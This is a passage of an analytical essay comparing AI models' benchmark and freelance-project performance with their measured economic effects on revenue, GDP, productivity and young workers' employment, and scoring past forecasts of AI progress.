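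A success rate of about one project in six is worth little to a client who can't tell in advance which projects will succeed. Suppose a client gives every project to Fable 5 first, spends the full $150 that the testers allowed for each, and pays a freelancer to redo the failures. At the average price of $633, the model saves 0.158 × $633 = $100 per project, which is less than the $150 spent on it, even before counting the time needed to check its work. The client would break even at a success rate of about 24%. Below that rate, it makes more sense to give the model only the kinds of project it usually gets right.

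### Professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks that professionals wrote based on their own work. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience and came from 44 occupations, from social work to film editing. According to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, a typical task supplies reference files and asks for something like a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts compare the model's version with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

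GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best model scored about 47% in the original study and about 74% in OpenAI's updated results. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%, but 74% is still very good.

Models are also working more efficiently. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort setting, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A turn is one round of acting and seeing the result.

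### Why the two scores differ

Project length doesn't seem to explain why models score lower on freelance projects than on GDPval tasks. If a project consisted of six pieces of work, and a model had the same 74% chance of succeeding at each as it has on a GDPval task, it would complete the whole project about 16% of the time (0.74⁶), which is almost exactly Fable 5's score. But if errors accumulated in this way, models would do worse on longer projects, and the Center for AI Safety found that they don't. Models failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, and finished some that take people hours. METR's time horizons, which treat tasks that take people longer as harder, therefore don't fit this kind of work.

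GDPval tasks also give the model much of the context it needs, which workers in real jobs often have to find for themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues found that adding more context improved results. The freelance projects don't test the ability to find context much either, because Mazeika and colleagues left out any project that required talking to the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that the tasks in both tests are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

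The standard of judgement is different too. An expert choosing between two reports may prefer the clearer one even if it contains a wrong figure, whereas a client may reject a whole project because of one serious fault. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed over 94% of the time. But when only 2.5% of projects pass, high agreement is likely even by chance, since two evaluators who each passed that share at random would agree about 95% of the time.

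The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists mostly of documents, while many freelance projects require an agent to operate design, video or audio software and judge the result by eye or ear. The Center for AI Safety considers such computer use one of the agents' weakest skills. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the agents lack some abilities, but these seem to include practical and visual skills as well as the common sense and self-direction that critics emphasize.

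In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that the models improved gradually across many kinds of work, rather than suddenly in a few. If this pattern continues, employers will get some warning before models can do a particular job.

### Patel's comparison of revenue and wages

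In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel took AI companies' low revenue as a sign that their models lack some capacities. He estimated that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and said the companies' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off".

Four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000, so if wages are $30 trillion, Patel's figure implies revenue of $3 billion a year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. To reach that from $3 billion, revenue would have had to grow more than thirtyfold in seven months. If the gap was three orders of magnitude, revenue would have started at $30 billion and only had to roughly triple, which is much more plausible. If Patel meant the gap between revenue and the trillions that companies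 would spend on true AGI, his figure was even further off.

The table updates the comparison for different estimates of wages.

| Yearly wages of knowledge workers | Revenue if Patel's figure were right | Wages divided by July 2026 revenue | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1 billion | 100 | 2.0 |
| $30 trillion | $3 billion | 300 | 2.5 |
| $50 trillion | $5 billion | 500 | 2.7 |

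So by July the gap was a factor of between 100 and 1,000, and slightly less if we include other AI companies. Revenue has kept growing, and in September Anthropic alone was earning about $65 billion a year.

Patel's main point still holds after the correction, since companies spend far less on models than on people. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of what models can do. In the earlier example, a model did a $100 job for $2. If all $100 billion of spending bought work at that rate, models would be doing $5 trillion worth of work, which would surely have shown up in employment. Most of the spending must therefore save companies less than that, or pay for things other than replacing workers. The example also shows how revenue could stay far below wages even if models did a large share of the work, because competition pushes their price towards the cost of running them.

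Revenue also leaves out what people gain beyond the price they pay. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimated this gain at $172 billion a year for American consumers, many of whom use the models for free.

### Building data centres and using models

AI's clearest effect on American output so far comes from building data centres rather than from the work models do in them. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle passed $400 billion in 2025 and will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026. He projects that the buildout will average 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways took.

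In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much the data-centre buildout has raised American output. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of this excess went on imports, which don't add to American output. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP, and his simulation gives the same figure. The stock market boom that came with the buildout also raised demand, which brings his total estimate to 0.6%.

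The construction part of this effect does not depend on whether the computers are ever used. Furman's estimate leaves out any productivity gain from using the models, and he calls the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large". The 0.6% is therefore not evidence about how capable the models are. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.66% is for productivity gains from using AI over ten years, so its closeness to the 0.6% is a coincidence.

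Productivity is a better measure of the effects of using the models. *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026) reports that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. This growth was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, so there is no sign of a recent surge.

Productivity has grown faster since late 2022 than before the pandemic, but AI probably explains little of this. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup mostly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found faster growth in industries that use more AI, but the difference accounts for little of the national change. A more optimistic blog post, *What is the impact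 of AI on productivity?* by aleximas, interpreted an upward revision of the data in March 2026 as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity.

A modest productivity gain from AI would be hard to detect. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, already more than the 4.6% Acemoglu expected it to affect within ten years. If AI had made this work 14.4% cheaper, as in Acemoglu's calculation, productivity would be about 0.8% higher. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which other changes could easily hide. The comparison is rough, because AI may have assisted with a task only by answering a quick question. Still, it suggests that people took up AI faster than Acemoglu assumed, without a large effect on the economy.

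### How companies use the models

Most companies that use AI don't use it for much. *L'IA s'installe dans les entreprises françaises* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French companies in early 2026. Of those with at least 20 employees, 67% used generative AI, mostly in limited or experimental ways, and only 31% of the users had noticed any gain in productivity. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found widespread but shallow use in a survey of American executives, who thought AI had raised productivity more than it measurably had.

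Among French companies, 38% said the main obstacle to doing more with AI was a lack of uses, which was the most common answer. This fits both explanations, because a company may lack uses either because a model can't do its work or because nobody has reorganised the work so that a model could do part of it. Researchers could tell these apart by asking outside specialists to try current models on the work of companies that gave this answer. If the specialists found many profitable uses within weeks, slow adoption would be the better explanation.

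Both explanations are also consistent with high GDPval scores and small productivity gains, because GDPval doesn't test whether a model can find out what a client wants or remember what went wrong last time.

### Young workers

Studies of employment seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. An occupation is more exposed if AI could do or help with more of its tasks. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The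 gap had been 15% a year earlier. The update found no comparable gap among more experienced workers and no widespread job losses.

In this study, employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge people can write down, such as textbook methods, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. We would expect this pattern if AI was affecting employment and models had learned most of what is in the textbooks but couldn't learn on the job.

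But the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap persists when they leave out technology companies and allow for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they take education into account. Some of the trends also began before people used generative AI widely, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

*Generative AI*, a French study from October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hiring. It reports that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment at companies that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies.

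Fewer people also left their jobs, which helps explain how hiring can fall without a loss of staff. Suppose a company of 100 people used to lose 15 a year and hire 15. If it now loses 10 and hires 10, it stays the same size but has a third fewer openings for new graduates. AI may be one reason companies are hiring less, but people also tend to stay in their jobs when the labour market is weak, which alone could produce the same pattern.

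Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. This is compatible with the 19% gap, because a graduate who fails to get a job as a programmer and takes one in a café lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The two results would conflict only if most of the young people who would otherwise have been programmers were out of work.

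Companies attributed more than 100,000 American job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. These attributions are weak evidence because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence on jobs is still inconclusive and that it is too early to say AI has harmed particular groups.

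### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of economic effect

People who forecast AI progress over the past two years mostly underestimated the models, but many correctly expected the economy to change slowly. Most of the comparisons below come from Todd, who scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
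| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
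| Effect on GDP and employment by now | Not large (most forecasters) | Not large |

Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. Experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out to be too optimistic.

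Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was close to the result on four of five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. But their scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual $65 billion.

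Patel wrote in December 2025 that models were becoming impressive as fast as optimists had predicted, but becoming useful only as fast as sceptics had predicted. The results for mathematics and GDP fit this well, but revenue doesn't, since by July customers were already paying more for the models than superforecasters had expected them to pay by December.

Forecasts of what models can do and forecasts of their economic effects need to be scored separately, because being right about one doesn't support the other. A critic who predicted in 2024 that AI would hardly affect GDP by 2026 was right, but this doesn't support a claim that the models couldn't do original mathematics. Someone who predicted the mathematics would still have been wrong to conclude that millions of office workers were about to lose their jobs.

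Forecasters remain cautious about more general abilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among respondents who assumed that this would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. A single occupation in which the best people stayed ahead would delay this milestone, so AI could take over most office work many years earlier.

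The institute collected these answers in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes proof and before Fable 5's result on freelance projects. Members of the same groups had underestimated progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to expect an earlier date. But even if they were wrong about mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, that doesn't mean they are equally wrong about work that depends on dealing with clients or learning on the job.

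The freelance projects are one way to track progress on less tidy work. Todd notes that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can be as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, which makes it easy to underestimate a model with a low score. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the ratio of the best agent's successes to its failures rose about sevenfold, from one success for every 39 failures to one for about every five. If the ratio rose sevenfold again by spring 2027, the automation rate would reach nearly 60%. Two results from different harnesses are a poor basis for a forecast, and a model could complete 60% of these projects without matching the best professionals in any occupation. But if the rate did rise that fast, a date around 2050 would be plausible only if some occupations were much harder to automate than the freelance work.
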